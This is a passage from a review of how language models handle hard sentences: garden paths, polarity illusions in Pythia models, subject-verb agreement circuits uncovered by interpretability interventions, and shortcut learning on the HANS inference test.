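Reasoning did not help every model. It lowered the scores of Qwen-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, by 28 to 51 points on the four garden paths. Qwen-32B gained 44 points on sentences like the one about the policeman but nothing on those like the one about the deer. The researchers ran each model only once with reasoning and eight times without it, so small differences mean little. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's improvement shows that low scores can quickly become outdated.

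### Why similarity to people peaks in the middle

Models show a gap like the human one between a difficult sentence and its control mainly when they are in a middle range of ability, which Amouyal and colleagues call the "sweet spot". The table gives results for sentences like the one about the chef.

| Model | Garden path | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1B | 39% | 40% | 1 point |
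| Qwen-14B, no reasoning | 34% | 79% | 45 points |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 65% | 98% | 33 points |
| o3, low reasoning | 95% | 100% | 5 points |

Gemma-1B does badly on both versions, and o3 does well on both. With high reasoning, o3 no longer does worse on the garden-path version. A large gap between the two versions is possible only when scores are middling, so the gap peaks among models of middling ability partly because of this limit. The peak does not show that these models process sentences as people do.

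How capable a model must be before the difference disappears depends on the construction. Llama-90B no longer did worse on nested clauses than on their controls, but it still did worse on three of the four garden paths.

The researchers' test also counts a difference of any size, so Gemma-1B's one-point gap qualifies as human-like, although it could easily be chance. The results differ on their other measure, which compares how people and models rank the seven structures by difficulty. Similarity to people generally increased with model size, and o4-mini came closest, with a correlation of 0.93. A weak model's ranking may mostly reflect which answer it tends to give, while a stronger model's can show real differences between structures.

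Comparing models with similar scores on the controls removes some of the effect of ability. On controls like "The complex housed married soldiers", Llama-11B scored 77%, GPT-4o 78% and GPT-5 on low reasoning 80%. On the matching garden-path sentences, they scored 66%, 59% and 45%, which are drops of 11, 19 and 35 points. General ability therefore cannot be the only factor that determines how strongly a garden path affects a model.

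## Polarity illusions across model sizes and training

The human pattern on garden-path sentences was clearest in models of middling ability. The NPI illusion depends on model size in a similar way, but the depth-charge illusion does not. Paape measured both illusions in models of different sizes trained on the same text, and followed one model through training.

### What the NPI test can show

The test uses three versions of an opening that stops just before the place where "ever" might come:

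- No shareholders that the executives misled have... (negation in the main clause)
- The shareholders that no executives misled have... (negation only in the embedded clause)
- The shareholders that the executives misled have... (no negation)

"Ever" is grammatical only after the version with "No shareholders". A model's ranking of the three versions by the probability of a negative polarity item (NPI) such as "ever" depends on which features of the sentence it uses.

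| Ranking | What would produce it |
|---|---|
| Embedded above main above none | A proximity rule, since the embedded "no" is three words nearer |
| Main equal to embedded, both above none | Accepting an NPI after any earlier negation |
| Main above embedded above none | Whatever causes the illusion in people |
| Main above embedded, embedded equal to none | The rule of English |

The human ranking is the hardest to interpret, because a mixture of the proximity rule and the rule of English can also produce it. Suppose the rule of English gives "ever" 10 points after a main-clause "no" and 0 after an embedded one, while the proximity rule gives it 4 after a main-clause "no" and 6 after an embedded one. The table shows weighted averages of the two rules' scores.

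| Weight on the rule of English | Main | Embedded | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A model that gradually replaced the shortcut with the rule would show the human ranking along the way, even if it had nothing like a human memory.

### Early results

Futrell and colleagues tested two LSTMs on 26 sets of sentences with "no" in the main clause, the relative clause, both or neither. A "no" in either position lowered the surprisal of the NPIs "ever" and "any". They concluded that the networks had linked NPIs to negations in the wrong clause, or perhaps had learned that any negative word permits an NPI anywhere after it.

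Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about one of the same networks. They took about 112,000 sentences like "Bill did not buy any books" from books and compared each with a version without the negation. The network strongly preferred the originals. But nearly half of the NPIs came two words after the negation, and the preference weakened at longer distances. The comparison sentences also had no misplaced negation, so a network that accepted an NPI after any earlier negation would have passed too.

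High scores on more recent tests have the same limitation. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve multilingual models on pairs like "She does not drink milk anymore" and "She drinks milk anymore". All twelve chose correctly in more than 98% of the English pairs, compared with 62% for a simple model based on sequences of up to five words.

Across the test's 33 languages, the twelve models averaged 94.5% on pairs that the simple model got right and 87.7% on the rest. This gap was 13 points for Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma model but only 3 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Small models therefore seem to depend more on short word sequences, but these pairs do not test whether a misplaced negation would cause errors in a model of any size.

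*Investigating a neural language model's replicability of psycholinguistic experiments* (Shin, Yi and Song, 2023) included misplaced negation in its tests of BERT, a transformer that fills a gap using the words on both sides. Across 150 sets of sentences, the average surprisal of "ever" was 1.3 with "no" in the main clause, 10.6 with a misplaced "no" in an embedded clause, and 12.2 with no negation. Humans show the same ranking, but the misplaced "no" lowered BERT's surprisal only about 15% as much as the correctly placed one.

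*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) found the NPI illusion in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. In all four, a misplaced "no" lowered the surprisal of "ever" but not the perplexity of the whole sentence. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, but one likely reason is that perplexity also reflects how unexpected "no" is in place of "the".

A misplaced "never" also lowered the surprisal of "ever" in all four models, although it does not fool people. A misplaced "did not" neither lowered the surprisal in the models nor fooled people. The models therefore distinguished between earlier negations, but not exactly as people do.

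### The NPI illusion in Pythia models

Paape used Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Like the PolyPythia models, they come with copies saved throughout training. They had learned only to predict the next word, with no further training to follow instructions.

Instead of measuring the probability of "ever" alone, Paape looked for the 50 likeliest three-token continuations of 72 openings in each of the three versions. A continuation counted as negative if it contained an NPI, such as "ever", "anything" or "at all", without a negation of its own to license it. The score compares the total probability of the two kinds of continuation:

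score = log(total probability of negative continuations) − log(total probability of the others)

For example, if negative continuations have a total probability of 4% and the others 40%, the score is the logarithm of 1/10, or about −2.3 with natural logarithms. A higher score means the model assigns relatively more probability to NPIs.

| Model | Ranking by score |
|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | Embedded above main |
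| Next size up | Main above embedded above none |
| Larger models | The same, with a shrinking gap between embedded and none |
| 12 billion parameters | Main above embedded, embedded equal to none |

The results for fully trained models are consistent with a gradual shift from a proximity rule to the English rule, with the human illusion in between. Michaelov and Arnett found a similar early reliance on nearby words for grammatical agreement.

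But the model with 1.4 billion parameters did not follow this sequence during training. Around step 1,000, it produced many NPIs after the embedded "no", more than after the main-clause "no". By step 10,000, it showed the grammatical pattern, with no illusion. The human ranking appeared only later in training, which ended at step 143,000.

If the illusion were left over from an early shortcut, it should not have returned after disappearing. The model might have learned it late in training from slips in the training text, which would be too rare to affect it earlier. But larger models should learn rare patterns better, and in Pythia the illusion weakened as model size increased. The reversal could also be due to chance in this one training run, which Paape sampled at only eight points. Repeating the test on several versions of the same model, trained in different random orders, would help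 settle this.

The scoring method may also hide a weak illusion. If a misplaced "no" raises the probability of "ever" from 0.001% to 0.01%, the word's surprisal falls by 3.3 bits, but it may still be too improbable to appear among the 50 most likely continuations. Paape added 0.001 to any category probability of zero before taking the logarithm, so two openings with no NPIs among their continuations would look alike on this measure.

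This could explain why GPT-3, which is probably much larger than any Pythia model, still showed the illusion in surprisal when Zhang and colleagues tested it. The version they tested had also been trained further, so the comparison is not exact. Measuring the surprisal of "ever" in the largest Pythia model would show whether its illusion had disappeared or had become too weak for Paape's score to detect.

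Finding the human ranking in a single trained model is therefore weak evidence for or against a shortcut. The model could be partway between the shortcut and the rule, or have shown the grammatical pattern earlier and then lost it. More NPIs after the embedded "no" than after the main-clause "no" is a clearer sign of a shortcut, because people do not show that ranking and the rule of English cannot produce it.

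### The depth-charge illusion grows with size

Paape studied the depth-charge illusion using 64 sets of openings such as "No detail is too small to be...". Its literal meaning requires a positive verb such as "noticed", since a detail can be too small to notice but hardly too small to miss. People under the illusion accept "missed" or "ignored" instead. The table gives five of Paape's eight openings and shows how the models' continuations changed with model size.

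| Opening | Literal continuation | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| No detail is too small to be... | noticed | More negative verbs |
| This detail is too small to be... | noticed | More positive verbs |
| This detail is not too small to be... | noticed | More negative verbs |
| This detail is too small and should be... | ignored | More negative verbs |
| This detail is too small and should not be... | noticed | More positive verbs |

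Larger models generally came closer to the literal continuation, but they moved away from it in the depth-charge sentence and in the version with "not too small". Even so, the largest model's score for the depth-charge sentence fell between those of the positive and negative controls, whereas people overwhelmingly give the sentence the negative reading. Based on this score, the trend might reverse in models with more than 12 billion parameters, but Paape calls this speculative.

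The sorting of continuations matters more here than in the NPI test, because "ever" and "at all" are fairly easy to recognise as NPIs, whereas Paape acknowledges that a "negative" verb is hard to define exactly. Paape sorted the continuations by hand, with some help from two other people and Anthropic's model Claude. A different sorting could change the size of the effect, but it would have to treat the openings differently to produce opposite trends.

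Shortcuts can prevent human-like errors as well as cause them, so small models' resistance to the illusion does not show that they understood the sentence. They could ignore "No" and complete "too small to be" with "noticed", which is also the correct completion when the whole sentence is read literally.

Zhang and colleagues found that only RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed a depth-charge illusion, and only in surprisal. But when "not" was added, as in "too trivial to not be ignored", all four models preferred the continuation that makes less sense. So even the two models without the illusion evidently did not work out the literal meaning of every such sentence.

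### A shortcut or an idiom

If "No X is too Y to Z" is an idiom, as some linguists argue, its stored meaning negates the final verb. English speakers would then understand "No detail is too small to be missed" as a promise to catch every detail.

The idiom is rare, so a model might need a large capacity or a lot of training to learn it. Paape predicted that a model would at first complete the sentence literally and later switch to negative verbs. The increase with size fits this prediction. If the prediction is right, the larger models' "error" reflects better knowledge of how people use English and should not count as evidence of a shortcut.

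The training results do not confirm the prediction. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, positive and negative openings began to separate around step 10,000, but the depth-charge sentence stayed grouped with the positive ones. This model may have been too small to learn the idiom. Tracking the largest model through training would be a better test.

Larger models also completed "This detail is not too small to be..." with negative verbs more often, which is a problem for the idiom account because this opening does not begin with "No". Paape suggests that the nearby "not" may trigger a proximity rule but sees no clear reason why larger models would rely on one more. A single shortcut, expecting a negative verb after any negation followed by "too", would explain the results for both openings. Alternatively, the idiom might be broader than "No X is too Y to Z". Counting how writers complete both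 patterns in Pythia's training text would help decide between these explanations.

Answers to questions do not show the same effect of size. Amouyal and colleagues asked models a question about head injuries whose literal answer is "yes", so a stronger illusion should lower scores, but they found no clear trend with size. For instance, Meta's Llama models with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters scored 38% and 43%, while a Qwen model with 14 billion scored 79%. These scores also depend on how readily a model answers "yes", so they are a weak check on Paape's finding, but they provide no reason to extend it beyond Pythia.

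### Could a language model infer the intended sentence?

Paape argues that a model trained only on next-word prediction cannot do noisy-channel inference about writers' mistakes, because it has no understanding of other minds. Paape concludes that if such a model still shows the illusions, the simplest explanation of human illusions does not need this inference either. Paape allows that the inference could still explain some differences between people and models, such as the stronger depth-charge illusion in people.

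One objection is that noisy-channel inference need not involve conscious thought about a writer. If the next word depends on the sentence the writer intended, then a good predictor has to take possible slips into account:

P(next word | words so far) = sum over intended sentences of P(intended sentence | words so far) × P(next word | intended sentence)

Suppose 2% of people who write "The shareholders that no executives misled have" meant to write "No shareholders that the executives misled have", and "ever" comes next in 10% of those cases. Even if "ever" never follows in the other cases, a perfect predictor would give it a probability of 0.2% (2% × 10%). The probability would be close to zero after the opening without negation, because it has no "no" to misplace. The predictor would show the illusion without representing a writer or a mistake, just as a model could copy attraction errors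 from its training text.

This objection works better for depth-charge sentences than for the NPI illusion. People write depth-charge sentences, so a model can learn the intended meaning from the surrounding text. But if models learned the NPI illusion from writers' slips with "no" and "ever", the illusion should grow stronger as they get better at prediction, and it did not in the Pythia models.

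Zhang and Gibson's account could explain this difference. They propose that readers swap the words in memory, so the error need not appear in the training text. A transformer has access to the exact words and would have nothing to reconstruct. The illusion could therefore come from noisy-channel inference in people and still disappear in a capable model. In small models, the illusion would have a different cause, such as a partly learned rule.

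Some chat models interpret sentences as noisy-channel inference predicts. People reinterpret "The mother gave the candle the daughter" more readily than "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", perhaps because writers are more likely to leave out "to" by mistake than to insert it. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports the same difference in ChatGPT, which reinterpreted the version without "to" 92% of the time. Vicuna, an open chat model, did not show this difference.

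Emura and Sugawara found that when models also had to solve sums, their errors on implausible sentences were especially common in constructions that depend on small words such as "by", "to" and "for", as in "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Noisy-channel inference predicts this pattern because such words are easy to lose or confuse, but a habit of relying on word order and plausibility would also produce it. All these models had training beyond next-word prediction, so the results do not directly address Paape's argument about models without it.

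In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, a language model supplied only the probability of each sentence the writer might have intended. The researchers took these candidate sentences from corrections that people proposed, and estimated how likely each slip was from the number of changes needed to reach the candidate. Together, these estimates accounted for variation in the strength of the illusion that other measures did not. The paper assumes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 show no comparative illusion on their own, so this result does not show that next-word prediction includes the error-correcting step.

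Zhang and Gibson's sentences, in which "many" and "few" fooled people more than "the" and "no", could provide a more direct test. If a model responds to any earlier negation according to its strength, "no" should produce a stronger illusion than "few", because it is the stronger licensor. In simple sentences without a relative clause, Shin and colleagues found that BERT's surprisal at "ever" was 0.7 after "No scandals have" and 1.5 after "Few scandals have". If a Pythia model showed a stronger illusion with "few" than with "no" when the word was in the wrong clause, sensitivity to negation alone would not explain it. If the illusion were stronger with "no", the model would show a pattern that people with unlimited time do not.

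## What the internal mechanisms of models show

Different mechanisms can produce the same errors, but researchers can test for a particular mechanism by changing a model's internal activity and measuring how its answer changes. If a model chose verbs based only on the nearest noun, altering its record of the subject would not affect its choice.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) describes an older network, an LSTM with 1,300 units. Two of these units carry the subject's number over long distances, one for singular subjects and the other for plural ones. Switching off either unit pushed accuracy towards chance on long-distance sentences with that type of subject, such as "The boy near the car smiles" for the singular unit. Other units hold the number of the most recent noun or verb, which is enough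 for "The boy gracefully smiles" but not for sentences where another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

The model therefore combined a mechanism that followed the subject with a recency heuristic, and this combination predicted errors on inner verbs. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the long-range units already hold the number of "boys" when "father" appears, so nothing keeps the number of "father" beyond "tree". A network trained on Italian did worse than chance on inner verbs like "watches". Italian speakers also made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, but stayed above chance.

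### Measuring what a component does

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, applied the same approach to transformers. They used pairs of openings that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". For each opening they calculated an agreement gap:

gap = log(probability of "is" / probability of "are")

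The gap should be positive after "The key" and negative after "The keys". Two measurements then show how much a component contributes to it.

Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when researchers replace the component's activity with its average over many sentences, which erases what it carried about this particular subject:

necessity = (original gap − gap after averaging) / original gap

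Sufficiency measures how far the gap moves when researchers replace the component's activity with its activity on the other opening:

sufficiency = (original gap − gap after swapping) / (original gap − gap on the other opening)

A component is 100% necessary if the model has no preference without it, and 100% sufficient if swapping its activity has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

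In pythia-1b, which has 1 billion parameters, the average gap was 3.48 on one set of openings and −3.48 on their partners, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.48). Averaging the activity of the circuit the researchers had identified reduced the gap to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping the activity moved the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. After the swap, the model made "are" about ten times as probable as "is", even though the text still contained "key".

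### A circuit that carries the subject's number

The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one of the model's 128 attention heads. It works in three steps:

1. At the subject, ten neurons respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other kinds of word.
2. The attention head carries this information to the last word before the verb.
3. At that word, eight neurons influence the choice of verb. Three favour the right form and five push against it.

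The opposing neurons have a real effect, since averaging all five widened the gap by about 25%.

Yao and colleagues compared the circuit with the full pathway through this head. The pathway contains about 115,000 neurons, and its necessity (83%) and sufficiency (88%) were only slightly higher than the circuit's. They do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number. They also chose some of the circuit's neurons by hand.

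They found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it on others:

| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No other noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
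| Wikipedia text | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

When the researchers transplanted the circuit's activity from a sentence with a relative clause into one with a prepositional phrase, sufficiency was at least 95%. A rule tied to a particular sequence of words would probably not transfer so well.

The circuit did much worse when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Its sufficiency fell to 42%, but the model preferred the right verb as strongly as before, so the model must partly rely on other components in these sentences. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons near the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. But the circuit also works after "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb, so the problem may be specific to adverbs.

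### Where attraction could enter

The fully trained model still makes agreement errors. It chose the right verb for both openings in 182 of 192 pairs (94.8%). All the errors came after openings where the other noun differed in number from the subject, and Yao and colleagues suggest that they are attraction effects. Errors that look like attraction therefore do not prove that a model ignores the subject, since a model can make them even when it carries the subject's number to the verb.

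But the circuit does not explain how the attractor interferes. Each pair differs only in the subject's number, so the interventions trace that number, not the attractor's. In the constructed relative-clause sentences, the other noun was always singular, so the plural attractors that most often mislead people never appeared.

The neurons that detect plurals may contribute to agreement errors. They respond to plural nouns in general, so "cabinets" would presumably activate them too. If the attention head took most of its information from "key" and a little from "cabinets", some of the plural signal would reach the verb. A singular attractor would add no such signal, which would explain why it causes fewer errors.

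Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that tend to have a recognisable meaning. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. The singular features had less effect. They conclude that the model treats plural as a mark that a noun either has or lacks, and they report similar results for two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

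The feature percolation theory of agreement attraction in humans also treats singular as just the absence of plural marking. This similarity doesn't favour that theory here, since an imperfect retrieval could pick up the same plural marking from the wrong noun. The imbalance between singular and plural also doesn't extend throughout pythia-1b, where some neurons near the verb respond specifically to singular subjects.

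Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature that Pythia-70m uses to produce plural verbs, but only when other words separate the subject from the verb. So even correct agreement can depend on different components in different sentences.

Yao and colleagues did not test whether attraction comes from the pathway that carries the subject's number. Researchers could test this by changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" while preventing the attention head from taking information from that word. If the attractor's effect disappeared, attraction would arise as the model retrieves the subject's number, as the memory account proposes. If the effect remained, it would more likely come from a separate route, perhaps one like the LSTM's short-range units.

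### Attention heads that track subjects

Finding an attention head that focuses on the subject does not show that the model depends on that head. Ryu and Lewis treated GPT-2's attention as memory retrieval and identified four heads that usually link a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced those heads to attend only to the wrong noun.

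Researchers gave the model openings such as "The flower by the bed is", which it might continue with "blooming" if it treats "flower" as the subject or "made" if it treats "bed" as the subject. They scored its preference between the two words on a scale where 1 matches its preference after "The flower is" and 0 matches its preference after "The bed is". The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72 when the attention heads could attend only to the wrong noun.

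On this measure, redirecting the four heads did not have a reliably larger effect than redirecting four heads chosen at random, but it did on a measure that used the probabilities of all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network may also carry information about the subject, or that the heads mattered more at an earlier stage of training.

The test concerns the meaning of the words after the verb, so it does not contradict the finding that one head carries most of the information about the subject's number in pythia-1b. But it weakens the evidence that Ryu and Lewis drew from these heads. Even if the heads' attention spreads out when the nouns compete, that may not be the main cause of the model's errors.

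Other studies of agreement provide less evidence about interference:

- Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, found that 12 of GPT-2's 144 heads were enough to come close to the full model's accuracy with simple subjects such as "Alice". A mixture of more complicated conditions required 125. A circuit from one kind of sentence may therefore be far too small for another, although Africa warns that the search method could have missed combinations of heads.
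- Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, found that models partly reuse the same attention heads for agreement across languages, in a study of 29 languages and five model families. They used pronoun subjects with no attractor and removed the examples that the models got wrong, so their results concern only successful agreement.

### Stable accuracy, changing components

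Yao and colleagues also followed pythia-1b through its 143,000 training steps. At step 2,000, it was already right on both openings in 99.0% of pairs, slightly better than at the end. The components responsible for agreement continued to change:

| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Score of the main early head | Score of the main late head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | Under 4% |
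| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The second column gives the estimated number of neurons needed to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. A head's score is the lower of its two percentages. Many of the same neurons remained important but gradually switched from one head to the other.

Ten versions of a model with 410 million parameters also learned agreement early. In the eight that trained normally, the number of neurons needed for agreement fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end of training. The other two had setbacks in training, and their circuits grew again when the setbacks occurred, in one case without any loss of accuracy.

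Similar accuracy can therefore come from quite different components, even within a single model, as with Guest and Martin's two clocks. But Yao and colleagues cite earlier work on Pythia models in which the components changed while the overall procedure stayed the same.

The small drop in accuracy is harder to explain. In pythia-1b, the number of pairs with an error rose from two at step 2,000 to ten at the end of training. If attraction were only left over from an early shortcut, it should have kept fading. Copying human slips also does not explain errors in which the model gives the wrong verb the higher probability. Yao and colleagues call the decline "somewhat mysterious". A change of eight pairs in one model may not mean much, but the ten smaller models also declined, from a median accuracy of 96.9% to 91.7%.

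### Structure and heuristics in garden-path sentences

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked inside Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b as they processed two kinds of garden-path opening:

- After the politician signed the bill...
- The guitarist knew the song...

In both examples, the last noun could be the object of the verb before it or the subject of a verb still to come. The researchers compared the probability of punctuation, which fits the object reading, with that of "was", which fits the subject reading. Both models favoured the object reading for the politician and the subject reading for the guitarist.

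Hanna and Mueller then searched for the features that most affected this preference. They found 65 in Pythia-70m for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for sentences like the one about the guitarist. They labelled each feature by looking at the text that activated it.

| Kind of feature | What activates it | Relevant to the structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Word detector, mostly in the early layers | A single word, such as "the" | Usually not |
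| Subject detector, in the later layers | Subjects of embedded clauses | Yes, it favours the subject reading |
| Object detector, in the later layers | Objects and nouns in prepositional phrases | Yes, it favours the object reading |
| Clause-end detector, in the later layers | Words that could end a subordinate clause | Yes, it helps separate the two readings |
| Uninterpretable feature | No clear pattern, or nearly all text | Unknown |

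The detector for "the" appears to be an irrelevant heuristic. The word fits either reading equally well, yet the feature changed which reading the model preferred. Most of the features were word detectors, but counting features does not show how much each kind contributes. Some word detectors may also pass on information that later features use to work out the sentence's structure.

To test the structural features, the researchers switched on the subject detectors at "bill", switched off the object detectors and adjusted the clause-end detectors. Pythia-70m then gave "was" a higher probability than punctuation. The opposite changes at "song" made punctuation more likely than "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The results held in a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each kind.

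The intervention worked less cleanly in Gemma-2-2b. For sentences like the one about the guitarist, it raised the probability of the punctuation to only 0.4% and cut the probability of "was" to about one in a billion. The punctuation was now more likely than "was", but nearly all the probability had shifted to other continuations.

Hanna and Mueller found that features for both readings of a garden-path sentence were active at the same time. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active. A classifier trained to recover grammatical relations from the model's activity also gave some probability to each reading. This fits the idea that models show small garden-path effects partly because they keep both readings available. Hanna and Mueller caution that a model can represent two readings without representing the conflict between them.

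They also examined how Gemma-2-2b answers questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Almost none of the features that guided its predictions during the sentence were important for its answers. The most influential features instead promoted "yes" or "no", and some of the "yes" features normally respond to phrases such as "Of course". Changing the earlier structural features had little effect on accuracy. A wrong answer from this model is therefore poor evidence of how it predicted the rest of the sentence.

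The labelled features are far from a complete explanation of the models' preferences. The researchers calculated a faithfulness score, which is 1 when the selected features alone reproduce a model's preference. In Pythia-70m, the scores were 0.20 for the guitarist sentences and about 3.5 for the politician sentences, where the selection had probably missed many features that favour the object reading. In Gemma-2-2b, they were 0.07 and 0.23. The interventions show that some structural features matter, but the faithfulness scores are too far from 1 for us to estimate what share of the preference comes from structure.

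### What a successful intervention can miss

An intervention can also appear to reveal a mechanism that the model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a made-up rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", which pythia-1b does not follow.

The model's activity contains one pattern that separates "man" from "woman" and another that affects whether the next verb is singular or plural. The researchers trained a search procedure to find a single value they could swap between sentences to make the model behave as if the verb's number depended on gender. The procedure combined the two unrelated patterns, so replacing the value for "man" with the value for "woman" made a plural verb more probable. A researcher who looked only at the effect of the swap could wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose the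 verb.

Testing whether a model needs a mechanism can help expose such mistakes. A search of the same kind found an apparent "carry the one" step in Llama-3.1-8b's addition, but removing the patterns behind it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Sutter and colleagues note that even this test is not conclusive, because a model may compensate for a missing part.

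The agreement circuit in pythia-1b is less open to this objection, because the researchers changed actual neurons and a whole attention head, which scored high on both necessity and sufficiency. They used a learned search to test the more specific claim that the head carries grammatical number along a single dimension. That dimension also passed both tests, at about 71% each, and changing the rest of the head's activity had almost no effect.

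### A question of proportion

The LSTM and Pythia-70m combined structure with a shortcut, so for models like these it makes more sense to ask how much each contributes in a given construction than to ask which one the model uses.

Results from the eleven transformers that von der Malsburg and Padó tested give a rough estimate of how strongly the subject and the attractor each affect agreement. In the prepositional-phrase sentences, the models preferred the singular verb by an average of 149 to 1 when both nouns were singular. A plural attractor reduced that preference to 31 to 1, while a plural subject reversed it to 38 to 1 in favor of the plural verb. On a logarithmic scale, the subject shifted the preference by 8.6 (ln 149 + ln 38) and the attractor by 1.6 (ln 149 − ln 31), so the subject's effect was more than five times as large.

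We can't tell from that ratio where the attractor's influence comes from. The ratio could result from a single retrieval step that gives "cabinets" a little weight, or from a recency heuristic working alongside a separate mechanism for the subject. Preventing the attention head from reading the attractor, as suggested above, could help distinguish these two explanations.

Researchers would also need to repeat such tests across constructions. The adverb sentences show that one model can use partly different components to get the same kind of agreement right, so the balance between structure and heuristics may also vary between constructions.

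None of these studies traces the mechanism behind the NPI or depth-charge illusions. The detailed circuits come from Pythia-70m, Pythia-1b and Gemma-2-2b, small models with at most about 2 billion parameters that learned mainly by predicting text. Larger chat models have had much more training, and many generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could change how they use an earlier reading of a sentence.

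It is also unclear whether the methods would work as well on larger models. Hanna and Mueller estimate that a nearly complete account of the garden-path preference would require many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and more than a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand. When they used language models to label the features, the labels tended to describe words and meanings and miss the grammatical patterns.

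## Whether error patterns predict failure on unfamiliar sentences

Whether a model relies on shortcuts matters most when it processes sentences unlike its training text. A shortcut fails when the surface feature it relies on predicts the wrong answer, so a model that follows one can do well on ordinary text and then get nearly every sentence of some new kind wrong. A model that uses the intended structure but sometimes retrieves the wrong word should make fewer errors, mostly in sentences with several plausible candidates for that word.

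New text can differ from familiar text in two ways. It may simply contain more of the difficult sentences, as in the earlier example of legal contracts. In that case, the error profile is enough to predict how far overall accuracy will fall, whatever causes the errors.

But new text may also contain words or structures that were rare in the model's training data, and then the error rate in each condition may change too. If a model finds the subject partly from meaning, its error rate after an attractor might rise from 4% to 40% when the words no longer suggest which noun does what. It is much less clear that a profile measured on familiar sentences can predict this second kind of change, and the four readings of model errors lead to different expectations about it.

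| Reading | Expectation for unfamiliar sentences |
|---|---|
| Human-like errors are signs of a shortcut | A model with strong attraction fails wherever the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Human-like errors come from imperfect memory | Errors stay limited and occur in the same conditions as before |
| Errors people do not make are signs of a shortcut | Models whose profiles differ most from the human one lose the most accuracy |
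| Error patterns alone cannot decide | The profile predicts little without tests on new sentences or of the model's internals |

### Shortcuts in drawing conclusions

Natural language inference provided a clear early demonstration of a shortcut failing. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding both sentences, or by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The shortcut gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

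McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that a standard training set for this task, MNLI, rewards the shortcut. It has 2,158 examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and 261 where it does not, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. They built a test called HANS around this shortcut and two narrower ones:

- The first sentence implies any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced".
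- The first sentence implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The artist slept".

HANS has 30,000 examples, and the shortcuts give the right answer in half of them. The researchers tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was among the best at the time and scored about 84% on ordinary examples. All four were nearly always right when the shortcuts were right, but mostly scored below 10% when the shortcuts were wrong, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

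Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they did about equally well on both halves of the test. The 95 workers were right 75% of the time when the first sentence implied the second and 77% of the time when it did not. Three linguists averaged 97%. The models failed one half of the test, and the shortcuts had predicted in advance which half it would be. This is good evidence for treating errors that people do not make as signs of a shortcut.

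An earlier study had found that the same version of BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object, so its performance on agreement did not predict this failure. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had the information it needed, but that training on MNLI had not taught it how to apply that information to inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, an increase of about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS. But those examples used the same sentence templates as the test, and BERT's results were mixed when the researchers left some templates out of training.

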